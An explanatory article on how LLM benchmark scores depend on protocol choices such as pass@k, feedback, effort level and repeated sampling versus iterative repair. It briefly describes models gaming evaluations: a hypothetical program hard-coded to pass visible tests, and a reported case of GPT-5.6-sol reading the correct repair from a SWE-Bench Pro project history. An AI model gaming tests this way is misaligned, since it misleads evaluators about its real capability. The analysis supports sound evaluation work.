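# How LLM Benchmark Scores Depend on Sampling Budget, Feedback, Conversation Depth and Other Evaluation Choices

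## What a benchmark score is a function of

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a procedure for grading the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to measure and compare large language models (LLMs). In a code benchmark, the model receives a description of what a program should do and writes the program. Software then runs tests, which give the program prepared inputs and compare its outputs with the correct ones. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced the benchmark HumanEval, counts a program as functionally correct if it passes a set of unit tests, which are short automatic checks of particular behaviors. The fixed set of tasks is the corpus, and the score is usually the share of the corpus that the model solves, so a model that solves 60 of 200 tasks scores 30 percent.

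This percentage depends on how the model was tested as well as on the model itself, though readers tend to take it as a property of the model when they see it next to the model's name on leaderboards, the public tables that rank models. Somebody had to decide how many programs the model could write for each task, what information it received after a failure, which tests graded the programs and whether a slow program was good enough. These decisions make up the protocol. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for evaluators by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, defines the term broadly and includes the selection of test items. A narrower definition, which covers all the choices about running and grading a benchmark but excludes the model and the tasks, makes it easier to trace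 causes.

### One task under three protocols

An invented task asks for a function that converts a duration, written as text, into minutes. Its description gives one example, "1h 20m", which should become 80. Four tests check that the function returns 80 for "1h 20m", 45 for "45m", 120 for "2h" and 0 for an empty string. Suppose a model usually writes a program that splits the text at the space and reads hours from the left piece and minutes from the right. This program returns 80 for "1h 20m" but crashes on "45m", which has no right piece.

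If the protocol allows one attempt, the model writes its usual program, the program crashes, and the task counts as failed.

Now suppose the model makes five independent attempts from the same description, and the task counts as solved if any of the five programs passes all four tests. The programs will differ because a language model chooses its words partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how much. At zero, the model always takes the most probable next piece of text, and higher values give less probable pieces a larger chance. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, outputs vary somewhat even at zero, for instance because of how providers batch requests. Four of the five programs split the text at the space and crash. The fifth looks for the letters h and m wherever they appear and reads the number in front of each. It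 passes all four tests, so the task counts as solved.

The model can also pass when it has five attempts with error messages. It again starts with its usual program, then receives a message that the program crashed on "45m". Its second version treats a text with a single piece as minutes, which fixes "45m" but turns "2h" into 2. The model then receives the correct answer, 120. Its third version checks which letter follows the number, also handles the empty text, and passes.

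In the example, the model, task and tests are identical, and only the protocol differs. The outcome could also have been the reverse. If each program has a one-in-five chance of being correct, five independent attempts will all fail about one time in three, and a model that receives error messages may keep patching a bad design until its attempts run out. Real tasks differ greatly in how likely a single attempt is to succeed. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* gives the probability that a single program from Codex-12B, an early code model, passes each of three HumanEval problems as 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Extra attempts raise the chance of a pass only slightly on the first problem but greatly on the second.

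Error messages can help a model pass the tests without writing a working function. A model that has learned that "45m" should give 45 could write a program that returns 45 for exactly that text and is still wrong for "50m". Evaluators can guard against this by letting the model see the results of some tests and keeping others hidden, to be used only for grading. In the example, the same four tests were used for both feedback and grading, so the success after error messages is weaker evidence of a working function than the success among independent attempts, where the model received no test results.

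Hidden tests can be too few as well. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) kept the HumanEval tasks and graded programs against a larger set of tests. Almost all scores fell, by up to 19.3 percent with one attempt per task and up to 28.9 percent with a hundred. Some programs that had passed the smaller original set were wrong.

### Model, corpus and protocol

Li, Fazzini and colleagues (2026), in *CUDA Beaver*, make this dependence explicit by writing the score as a function with three arguments:

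pass@k(M, C, A)

Here pass@k is the share of tasks solved by at least one of k attempts. M is the fixer, the model that must repair a failing program. C is the corpus, and A is the list of protocol choices. In the duration example, M and C stayed constant while A changed. *CreditAudit* (2026) takes the same position in different notation. It treats capability as conditional on the setting in which people question the model, and a leaderboard with one fixed protocol as a narrow slice of that capability.

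The effect of a protocol depends on the model, so readers cannot convert a score from one protocol to another by adding or subtracting a constant. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, contains an example. Evaluators can grade a multiple-choice test by comparing the probabilities that the model assigns to the options, or they can let the model write out an answer and grade that. On a test called RedSage-Bench, Gemma-4 scored 86.6 percent by probabilities and 45.7 percent by written answers, while Qwen3.6 scored 59.2 percent by probabilities and 85.9 percent by written answers.

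Some protocol choices matter much less. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compares four software packages for running GPQA-Diamond, a test of 198 multiple-choice questions. The packages word the prompt differently, and their default temperatures are 0.0, 0.5 or 1.0. When Epoch AI ran the open model gpt-oss with different prompts and temperatures, the model's average score ranged from 74 to 80 percent. Chance alone could explain that difference on such a short test.

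In published results, all three arguments may change together. The forum post *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* traces how Anthropic has run SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs. Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the 500 tasks and gave it a planning tool as well as tools for running commands and editing files. For Claude 4, it ran all 500 tasks, removed the planning tool and turned reasoning off. For Opus 4.6, it turned reasoning on and averaged 25 trials. A rise in the score from one release to the next therefore reflects changes in the protocol and, in one case, the corpus, as well as improvement in the model. In January 2026, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards institute NIST, described consistent practices as only beginning to emerge.

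### CUDABeaver

Li and colleagues devised their notation for CUDABeaver, a benchmark that varies several protocol choices on the same tasks and models. It concerns programs written in CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many calculations at once. Faults in CUDA programs are hard to trace because an error may surface only at a later step.

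Each of CUDABeaver's 213 tasks starts from a program that already fails. Language models produced 196 of these failures while generating GPU code, and Li and colleagues made the other 17 by editing a model's program until it broke. Of the 213 programs, 105 do not compile, 45 give wrong results, 41 have performance faults, 18 crash because of memory errors and 4 exceed the time limit. The benchmark includes only failures that recur reliably, amount to more than a one-character typo, and have been repaired correctly by a model at least once.

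In CUDABeaver, every fixer starts from the same broken program, which separates debugging from writing. When a model writes its own first program and then revises it, a good first draft and skill at repair both raise pass@k, so the score mixes the two. Each fixer receives the task description, the broken program, the error log, and the code that builds and tests the program. The seven fixers are GPT-5.4, GLM-4.7, Kimi-k2.6, Gemma-4-31B-it, Qwen3.6-27B, Qwen3.6-Plus and MiniMax-M2.7, which was added late and included in only two of the four comparisons.

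Under the default protocol, a fixer has up to five attempts, which the paper calls iterations, at a temperature of 0.7. After a failed attempt, it receives level L3 feedback, which is the part of the test log that fits the type of error. The next input contains the original broken program and its error, plus the last four rounds of attempt and feedback. With at most five attempts, this includes every earlier round. A repair passes if its output is correct and it runs at least 0.7 times as fast as a reference program, so it may take about 1.4 times as long.

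The fixer gets at most five attempts. The loop ends early if a program passes or the fixer stagnates, for example by submitting the same program twice in a row. Only four attempts count when the fixer itself produced the failure. The same test code provides both the feedback and the grade. Li and colleagues describe no separate hidden tests, but they do search submissions for forbidden shortcuts, such as calls to ready-made library routines.

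From this default, Li and colleagues varied four choices:

| Protocol choice | Default | Settings compared |
|---|---|---|
| Speed threshold (A₁) | 0.7 | Eight values, from 0 (no speed requirement) to 1.5 |
| Use of the five attempts (A₂) | Successive repairs | Successive repairs; independent attempts |
| Feedback after a failure (A₃) | L3 | Five levels, starting with no feedback |
| Earlier rounds kept (A₄) | 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |

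The function's arguments are not fully independent. The richest feedback needs measurements available only for models that run on the evaluators' own machines, so A depends partly on M. The speed threshold is meaningful only relative to the reference programs in C. The corpus also sets the general level of the scores. When Li and colleagues sorted the tasks by difficulty, no fixer had solved about 44 percent of them, and they deliberately kept these tasks so that stronger models would have room to score higher. Without them, every fixer's score in that sorting would be about 1.8 times as high.

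### Swing, and changing one choice at a time

Li and colleagues measure the effect of a single protocol choice by its swing:

swing(M, C, Aᵢ) = highest pass@k(M, C, A) − lowest pass@k(M, C, A)

Swing is the difference between a model's highest and lowest scores when the choice Aᵢ runs through its settings and all the other choices stay at their defaults. A fixer that scores 24, 30 and 27 percent under three settings has a swing of six percentage points. Li and colleagues took this measure from sensitivity analysis, the study of how a result depends on its inputs, and applied it to protocols. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, had already computed a similar difference for language models. They altered only the formatting of prompts, such as separators and capital letters, and called the gap in score between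 the best and the worst format the spread. For changes in the order of the models, Li and colleagues use Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between two rankings.

Statisticians call this design one-at-a-time variation. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017) criticize it in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* but acknowledge its appeal, since any change in the result must come from the one factor that changed. It also takes only 16 combinations here. Li and colleagues put the full grid at 360 combinations for each fixer (the eight thresholds they list would make it 320) and judged it intractable for seven fixers. One comparison does not fully isolate a single choice. The independent attempts ran at a temperature of 1.0 and the successive repairs at 0.7, so temperature could contribute to any difference between them.

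The price of the design is that it leaves out interactions, the cases in which the effect of one choice depends on another. Suppose a fixer had these scores, in percent:

| | One earlier round kept | Four earlier rounds kept |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 20 | 20 |
| Full feedback | 25 | 35 |

Starting from full feedback and four rounds, shortening the history lowers the score by 10 points, and removing feedback lowers it by 15. A protocol with one round and no feedback scores 20 percent in the table, not the 10 percent predicted by adding the two losses. In this invented case, old attempts are useful only together with the feedback on them, so shortening the history does no further damage once the feedback is gone. *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (2026), a review of methods for valuing investments, calls the neglect of joint effects the crucial limitation of all one-at-a-time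 approaches. Its example is the product of quantity and price, where the effect of each depends on the size of the other.

Saltelli and colleagues show geometrically how much such a design leaves out. Three factors span a cube. Changing one factor at a time from the center can reach the middle of each face but never a corner, so every tested point lies within the largest sphere that fits inside. That sphere fills about half of the cube. With ten factors, its share falls to a quarter of one percent. CUDABeaver has only four choices, but the 16 combinations it tests leave about 95 percent of the grid untested, including every protocol that differs from the default in two choices. Its results cover only protocols near the default and don't measure how the four choices combine.

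A swing also depends on which settings the evaluators tried. Trying another setting can widen the gap between the highest and lowest scores but can't narrow it, so the swing over a sample of settings is a lower bound on the full range. Sclar and colleagues drew ten random formats for each task, found a median spread of 7.5 percentage points, and treated their figures as lower bounds for this reason. How far the full range exceeds the bound depends on which settings count as reasonable. If a speed threshold of 100 were included, hardly any repair would pass at that setting, and the full range would be almost as large as the highest score.

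The inequality holds for exact scores, but a benchmark run only estimates them. With 213 tasks and a score near 30 percent, randomness in the model's outputs can give the result a standard deviation of up to about three points. The highest of several noisy results will normally exceed the lowest even if the settings make no difference. A swing of two or three points is therefore weak evidence that a choice matters, but chance is unlikely to explain a swing of twenty.

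## The number of attempts allowed

A model that fails a task on its first attempt may succeed on its tenth, so a score means little unless the protocol fixes the number of attempts. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* reports that Codex solved 28.8 percent of the HumanEval problems with one attempt each and 70.2 percent with a hundred. In pass@k notation, these scores are pass@1 and pass@100. The mathematics below assumes repeated sampling, in which every attempt starts afresh from the same prompt, and does not apply to iterative repair, in which each attempt depends on earlier failures.

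### Estimating pass@k

The direct way to measure pass@5 is to have the model write five programs for each task and count the tasks with at least one passing program. The result is noisy because each task contributes only a yes or a no. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* instead generates a larger number of programs, n, for each task and calculates how often a random group of k of them (here, five) would include one that passes.

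Suppose c of the n programs pass, which leaves n − c failures. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a (this C has nothing to do with the corpus). There are C(n, k) possible groups of k programs, and C(n − c, k) of them contain only failures. The share of groups with at least one pass is therefore

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

and the benchmark score is the average of this quantity over all tasks. If fewer than k programs failed, every group contains a pass and the quantity is 1.

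The estimator is unbiased, meaning its average over many runs equals the true pass@k. Any k of the n programs are k independent attempts, so the probability that a group of k contains a pass is the true pass@k. Averaging over all such groups keeps this expected value and reduces the noise.

If a model writes ten programs for a task and two pass, the formula gives a pass@1 of 1 − 8/10 = 0.20. The ten programs can form 252 groups of five, and 56 of those contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78.

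Calculating pass@5 directly from the observed pass rate gives a result that is too low on average. With an observed rate of 0.2, this shortcut puts the chance that at least one of five attempts passes at 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 0.67. That would be correct if the true rate were 0.2, but the evaluator has only an estimate from ten programs. A model with a true rate of 0.2 will sometimes pass none of its ten programs and sometimes four. Averaged over all such outcomes, the formula gives the correct 0.67, while the shortcut gives only 0.59. The shortcut is too low because pass@5 rises more slowly as the pass rate increases, so overestimating the rate raises the result less than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it.

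Evaluators generate different numbers of programs per task to compute a score. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* used 200 for values of k up to 100. *PythonSaga* (2024) notes that the developers of the code model StarCoder used 200 for open models but 20 for models they accessed through a company's API. With 20 programs, the smallest nonzero pass rate an evaluator can observe on a task is 5 percent, and the formula cannot estimate pass@100.

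The best temperature also depends on k. For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. A higher temperature makes the attempts more varied, which helps when one success is enough. Evaluators who use the same temperature for every k favor the values of k that suit that temperature.

### Other ways to score several attempts

Suppose a model answers a mathematics question five times with 12, 15, 12, 9 and 12, and the correct answer is 15. Pass@5 counts the question as solved because at least one answer is correct. Majority voting counts it as failed because the most common answer, 12, becomes the final one. Under best-of-5, a selector such as a second model picks one of the five answers, and the question counts as solved only if it picks 15. A stricter rule requires all five attempts to be correct, so the question would fail.

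| Measure | Task counts as solved if | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| pass@k | At least one attempt is correct | What the model can reach when a reliable check finds the correct attempt |
| Majority voting | The most common answer is correct | Whether the correct answer is the model's most frequent one |
| Best-of-k | The selected attempt is correct | The model and its selector together |
| All k correct | Every attempt is correct | Reliability over repeated use |

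The gap between pass@k and best-of-k can be large. Codex-S, a version of Codex with further training on standalone functions, solved 37.7 percent of HumanEval problems with one attempt. With a hundred attempts, it produced at least one correct solution for 77.5 percent of them. Selecting the attempt to which the model assigned the highest average probability raised the score from 37.7 to 44.5 percent, about a sixth of the possible gain. A user without tests to run would have had a success rate close to 44.5 percent.

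Majority voting can discard correct answers in the same way. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) asked language models factual questions and found that voting over 32 answers brought only marginal gains. The samples included many of the correct answers, but wrong answers were more common.

As k grows, the all-k score falls while pass@k rises. If each of five independent attempts at a task has a 90 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success is almost 100 percent, and the chance of five successes is 59 percent. The first figure may matter to a developer who can test every program, while the second is more relevant for an agent that handles customers' refunds unsupervised.

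### Why rankings reverse

Model A always solves one half of the tasks and never solves the other half. Model B solves every task with a probability of 0.2 at each attempt. Their scores, in percent, are:

| Attempts (k) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Model B | 20 | 36 | 49 | 59 | 89 |

A leads up to k = 3, and B leads from k = 4. More attempts don't help A, because it solves each task either every time or never. At large k, the score depends mostly on how many tasks a model solves rarely and how many it never solves. Whether a model solves a task rarely or never barely affects pass@1. Under the all-k rule, A leads at every k, and its lead grows as k increases.

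A leaderboard that reports only pass@1 ranks model A first. That is the right order for a user who will take the first answer, but not for one who can sample ten answers and check them automatically.

### Models before and after reinforcement learning

The best-known real case of crossing curves involves reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a common way to train models to reason. Developers have a base model write several answers to each problem, check the answers automatically, and adjust the model to make correct answers more likely and wrong ones less likely. This usually raises pass@1.

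In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models' performance on mathematics, programming and visual problems before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models scored higher when k, the number of attempts, was small, but the base models overtook them as k grew, often within tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about nine percentage points higher than its trained version at k = 128. In a separate training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent while pass@256 gradually fell.

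Yue and colleagues inferred that the training makes existing solutions easier to sample but adds no new ones. In support of this, they also found that the base model solved almost every problem that the trained model solved on AIME 2024, a US mathematics competition, and that it assigned high probability to the trained model's answers. A loss of variety explained only part of the crossing, because the trained model still fell behind when they raised its temperature until its outputs were as varied as the base model's. A model that instead learned from a stronger model's solutions stayed ahead of its base model along the whole curve.

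Two replies look at individual problems instead of total scores. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes the loss to problems that the base model rarely solves, where the model may commit to a wrong approach during training before it samples a correct answer. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) disputes the inference that the model learns nothing new. During training, some problems that the model could not solve in 256 attempts became solvable within that limit, while others stopped being solvable. A lower pass@256 means only that more problems were lost than gained. Training only on problems with no success in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on both benchmarks tested.

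### Testing whether a crossing is real

Both sides of this dispute relied on plots in which two curves cross. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, points out that such a plot can mislead even when each point has an error bar. The values at neighboring k come from the same sampled answers, so they tend to rise and fall together. By chance, a few problems can push one curve below the other across a whole range of k.

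Yang's test subtracts the base model's pass@k from the trained model's for each problem at every k. It then simulates chance variation thousands of times, each time giving every problem a random weight that stays the same at all values of k, which preserves the correlation between neighboring points on the curve. The simulations produce a band that should contain the whole true difference curve with 95 percent confidence. The test counts a crossing as established only if the band lies entirely above zero at some k and entirely below zero at a larger k.

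Few published crossings meet this standard. Yang tested nine public models, with limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per answer (tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). One passed narrowly, but failed after a correction for the number of tests run. Yue and colleagues had used four of the nine models. The curves for all four visibly crossed, between k = 25 and k = 74, but three of these crossings could have been due to chance.

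If a model did not pass, that is only weak evidence against a crossing, because the tests had little power. For one of the nine models, Yang estimated that a test using 1,000 problems with 256 answers each would detect a true loss of the estimated size only about a fifth of the time. Adding problems increases power much more than adding answers per problem. For another model, about a million answers spread over 4,000 problems gave an 88 percent chance of detecting the loss, compared with 49 percent for the same number spread over 1,000 problems.

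The token limit turned out to matter as much as k. Base models tend to write longer answers, and an answer that reaches the limit before giving a result counts as wrong. Yang compared DeepScaleR-1.5B with its base model on the same 1,000 problems under three limits:

| Token limit | Base answers cut off | Trained answers cut off | Crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 30.6% | 12.2% | None |
| 16,000 | 15.5% | 1.9% | Visible, not established |
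| 32,000 | 5.6% | 0.4% | Established |

On programming problems with a limit of 8,000 tokens, two trained models scored higher than their base model when allowed one attempt (k = 1). With a limit of 2,000 tokens, both scored lower than the base model at every k up to 64.

Yang then assembled 1,060 competition problems that did not overlap with DeepScaleR's training data and allowed 32,000 tokens. Two models with 1.5 billion parameters showed established crossings, beating their base models at one attempt but falling behind with more. DeepScaleR led by 7.6 points at k = 1 and trailed by 2.0 points at k = 128, first falling behind somewhere between k = 11 and k = 61. ProRL's lead was 11.4 points and its deficit 2.1. Both losses were small compared with the gains at one attempt. Two models with 7 billion parameters showed no established loss.

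The losses came from a few problems. Of the 1,060 problems, the base model solved 33 at least once in 128 attempts that DeepScaleR never solved, and the count for ProRL was also 33. Without these problems, both trained models stayed ahead at every k. Removing problems that a model failed is bound to raise its score, so Yang also tried removing the 33 hardest problems that the base model had solved, regardless of the trained model's results, and the crossings remained. On the problems they had lost, the trained models mostly completed their answers but kept reaching the same wrong result. The training also had uneven effects. The base model solved each of two AIME 2024 problems in 14 of 128 attempts, while ProRL solved one in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none.

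### Whether a gain at one attempt has a price

Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, argues from theory that the loss is unavoidable under stated conditions. In the paper's mathematical model, a language model attempts each problem by picking one of several solution strategies, which are the same for all problems. Training shifts probability toward strategies that succeed on more problems. Since the probabilities must add up to one, the other strategies become less likely.

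An invented example with three problems shows how training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@5. Strategy S always solves problems 1 and 2, strategy T always solves problem 3, and neither solves anything else. The base model uses S with probability 0.6 and T with probability 0.4, and training changes this to 0.9 and 0.1. Pass@1 rises from 53 to 63 percent because S solves two problems and T solves only one. Pass@5 falls from 97 to 80 percent because the model now often makes all five attempts without using T, which it needs for problem 3.

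The theorem first assumes that each strategy solves some problems that no other strategy solves. Any change that raises pass@1 must then lower the chance of success on at least one problem. To prove that the pass@k curves cross, the theorem also assumes that only strategies with below-average success solve the hardest problems. Those problems then become even harder, and the base model must have the higher pass@k once k is large enough. Without this second assumption, the curves need not cross.

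The first assumption is strong. In Liu's counterexample, each strategy is the best one for some problem, yet a near-universal strategy can take probability from the others without reducing success on any problem. The mathematical model also fixes the list of strategies in advance and gives the base model some probability of using each, so it excludes the possibility that training creates a new one. Liu claims nothing about particular language models beyond what published curves show. The theorem explains how a loss can arise, but whether one occurs must be measured for each model. AceReason, one of Yang's 7-billion-parameter models, shows a loss without a crossing. It failed every attempt at 14 problems that its base model had solved, but scored higher than the base model at every k up to 128.

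Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, report trained models that still outperform their base models at large k. The usual training method compares each answer with the others in its group, so a problem contributes nothing to training if all its answers are wrong. Cai and colleagues sampled 256 answers per problem to find problems at or just beyond the limit of what the model could solve, trained the model on a few solutions from a stronger model, and then continued with ordinary reinforcement learning. They ran three rounds of this, each with 20 selected problems. Averaged over five models and three mathematics benchmarks, their method raised pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, while plain reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Of 538 problems that the base models had not solved in 256 attempts,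 226 became solvable after training.

These results contradict Yue and colleagues less directly than the title suggests, because the method includes solutions from a stronger model, and they had already found that such solutions expand the range of problems a model can solve. The starting scores were also remarkably low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B solved none of the AIME 2024 problems with one attempt at each and 16.7 percent with 256, even though it was built for reasoning. If a length limit cut off many of its answers, some of the improvement could come from learning to finish within the limit.

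Reinforcement learning without a teacher can also help at fairly large k. On factual questions, Yang and colleagues' trained models clearly outperformed the untrained ones up to k = 64, and the gap narrowed toward k = 256. With one or two attempts, the trained models matched the untrained models' scores with 16 or 32. Training on questions that the model had failed in all 128 attempts recovered 83 percent of the full gain, because correct answers occasionally appeared during training and the method reinforced them. A model that fails a problem 128 times may therefore still have a small chance of solving it, which weakens any claim about which problems a model cannot solve.

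### When a large k rewards guessing

Critics of pass@k object that with enough attempts a model will hit the correct answer by luck. This problem is worse when there are fewer possible answers and the check is less strict. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a random guesser scores 25 percent at one attempt, 68 percent at four and 94 percent at ten, so pass@k is nearly useless there for k above one or two. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would hit the right one about 23 percent of the time, and informed guesses would do so more often.

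Programs are much harder to guess, because a random program almost never passes a full set of tests. Weak tests make guessing easier. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* applied stricter tests to HumanEval, and the largest drop in scores came with a hundred attempts rather than one, as one would expect if additional attempts give wrong programs more chances to pass weak tests.

Luck could also distort the comparison between base and trained models. In an experiment by Yang, a base model gave an average of 18.2 different answers per problem, while versions of it trained with reinforcement learning gave about four. More varied answers are more likely to include a lucky guess, which would favor the base model at large k. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that the models solved less than 5 percent of the time. On GSM8K, a set of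 school math problems, the base model had at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. The samples are small, but they make guessing an unlikely explanation for most of the base models' successes. The crossings on programming problems are further evidence against guessing.

The number of attempts, k, has no natural upper limit. Yue and colleagues concede that with an astronomical number of attempts, even random text would contain a correct solution. A large k is informative when someone could realistically make that many attempts and recognize a success, for example with a proof checker. It is also informative in tests of dangerous capabilities, where one success may be enough to cause harm.

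### Token and effort budgets

Evaluators can also enlarge the sampling budget by letting each attempt run longer. Reasoning models write intermediate text before they answer, and many have an effort setting, with levels such as low, medium and high, that changes how they work. A token limit instead cuts the model off. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports that accuracy on the factual test SimpleQA improved by more than six percent when the reasoning budget of two Gemini 2.5 models rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, because the models had often been unable to finish within 256 tokens. Raising the budget to 2,048 tokens did not improve accuracy further.

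In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) ran eight models at different effort levels on the same tasks with the same prompts. Some of the models' scores are below, in percent. AIME 2026 has 30 problems, which each model attempted ten times. Terminal-Bench has 89 tasks, which each model attempted once by typing commands. The highest effort level is "xhigh" for GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Sonnet 5 and "max" for the other two models shown.

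| Model and benchmark | None | Low | High | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol, AIME 2026 | 55.3 | 96.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, AIME 2026 | 79.7 | 72.3 | 96.7 | 97.3 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Terminal-Bench | 66.3 | 76.4 | 85.4 | 82.0 |
| Kimi K3, Terminal-Bench | – | 77.5 | 80.9 | 73.0 |
| Inkling, Terminal-Bench | 42.7 | 31.5 | 36.0 | 37.1 |

Changing the reasoning effort can reverse a ranking, as changing k can. On AIME 2026, Claude Sonnet 5 led GPT-5.6-sol by 24 points without reasoning and trailed it by 24 points at low effort. However, each developer defines its own effort levels, so two models set to the same level may have different budgets.

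In most of the comparisons, the highest effort level gave the best or nearly the best score. The exceptions on Terminal-Bench are hard to interpret because there was only one run per task. GPT-5.6-sol solved 76 tasks at high effort and 73 at the highest, gaining five and losing eight, but luck alone can produce such a change. When Sun and colleagues analyzed four runs per task on another benchmark, tasks flipped from solved to unsolved about as often as chance would predict, so they do not claim that more effort made particular tasks harder.

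There is firmer evidence that additional reasoning can fail to help. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* found that, on knowledge questions, o4-mini wrote more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at higher effort with almost no change in accuracy. GPT-5 gained 3 to 5 percent between low and medium effort on FRAMES, a test of multi-step questions, but did not improve further at high effort. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) used purpose-built tasks to find cases in which longer reasoning reliably lowers accuracy, while accuracy stayed high on standard arithmetic benchmarks.

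*The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) found that models write more on harder problems, so long answers would be wrong more often than short ones even if the additional reasoning helped. A fair test of whether length helps has to change the budget on the same problems, as Sun and colleagues did.

Higher effort can also raise a score without better reasoning. In the original version of SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of software repairs, the files include a project history that may contain the correct repair. GPT-5.6-sol looked at this repair on 15.9 percent of tasks at low effort and 75.0 percent at the highest effort, and its score rose from 61.4 to 77.3 percent. After Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, it scored 59.1 percent at both effort levels. They used only 44 tasks, so they could have missed a modest benefit of effort,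 but most of the original gain seems to have come from looking up the correct repair.

Higher reasoning effort raises costs even where it does not raise scores. On SWE-Bench Pro tasks that GPT-5.6-sol solved at every effort level, the average cost rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at the highest. Turning reasoning off does not always save money, because a model may then need more steps. On tasks that GPT-5.6-luna solved both without reasoning and at low effort, it made 21.5 calls per task without reasoning and 5.4 at low effort, and running without reasoning cost 4.58 times as much. These cost differences can affect scores when a benchmark limits spending. SWE-Bench Pro counts a run that costs more than $5 as failed, even if the repair is correct.

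Sun and colleagues also tested a mixed budget, in which a model starts at its lowest effort and retries at its highest only if an external check finds the first attempt wrong. On Terminal-Bench, this raised Kimi K3's score from 73.0 percent at fixed maximum effort to 84.3 percent and cut the cost by 30.5 percent. However, the mixed budget changes the number of attempts as well as the effort, because it allows up to two attempts instead of one. Its score is therefore a form of pass@2, and some of the improvement would probably have appeared if the model had tried twice at the same effort.

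## Independent attempts against successive repairs

An evaluator who allows five attempts per task must also choose between repeated sampling and iterative repair. Both produce a score called pass@5, but variety among fresh attempts helps in repeated sampling, whereas iterative repair depends on how well the model uses feedback.

### The two procedures

Repeated sampling works as follows:

1. The model receives the task description and writes a program.
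2. Software runs the tests.
3. If the program fails, the evaluator discards it and returns to step 1 with the same prompt.

Iterative repair starts in the same way but keeps the failure:

1. The model receives the task description and writes a program.
2. Software runs the tests and records any error.
3. If the program fails, the evaluator adds the program and the error to the prompt and asks for a corrected version.
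4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until a program passes or the attempts run out.

Independent attempts need a temperature above zero, or they would be nearly identical. They can all run at once, while each repair has to wait for the previous test results. In a debugging benchmark such as CUDABeaver, both procedures start from a broken program. For each independent attempt, the model receives that program and its error, but none of its own earlier repairs.

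### When a repair is better than a fresh start

Suppose a model solves a task with probability 0.2 at each fresh attempt. At least one of five independent attempts then passes with probability 1 − 0.8⁵, or 0.67. Under iterative repair, the first attempt also has a chance of 0.2, and the rest depends on the chance r that a repair works. The probability of a pass within five attempts is

1 − 0.8 × (1 − r)⁴

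which gives 0.58 for r = 0.15 and 0.81 for r = 0.30. The two procedures tie at r = 0.2, so repair wins if a repair is more likely to succeed than a fresh start.

Real tasks vary in difficulty, so a failure is evidence that the task is hard. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 tasks with probability 0.4 at each attempt and never solves the other 50. Its first attempts solve 20 tasks on average. The 80 failures include the 50 impossible tasks and 30 others, so a second fresh attempt solves 40 percent of those 30, which is 12 tasks, or 15 percent of the failures. A repair method that fixes 15 percent of the failures is therefore exactly as good as trying again, even though first attempts solve 20 percent of all tasks. A fair comparison has to measure both procedures on the same failed tasks. Five independent attempts solve about 46 of the 100 tasks, compared with 67 if every task had a 20 percent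 chance of being solved at each attempt.

The chance of a successful repair also depends on the type of error. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) tested iterative repair with seven models on HumanEval. The models repaired about 77 percent of name errors, in which a program uses something it has not defined, about 66 percent of syntax errors, and only about 45 percent of errors in which the program ran but returned a wrong result. An error message identifies an undefined name exactly, while a wrong result may mean the whole approach is wrong and a fresh start would be better.

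On some tasks, every independent attempt fails. *KernelBench* (2025), which introduced a benchmark for writing GPU programs, reports 34 tasks for which the model DeepSeek-V3 produced no correct program in 100 attempts. Only new information or a different model could make much difference on those tasks.

### What counts as an equal budget

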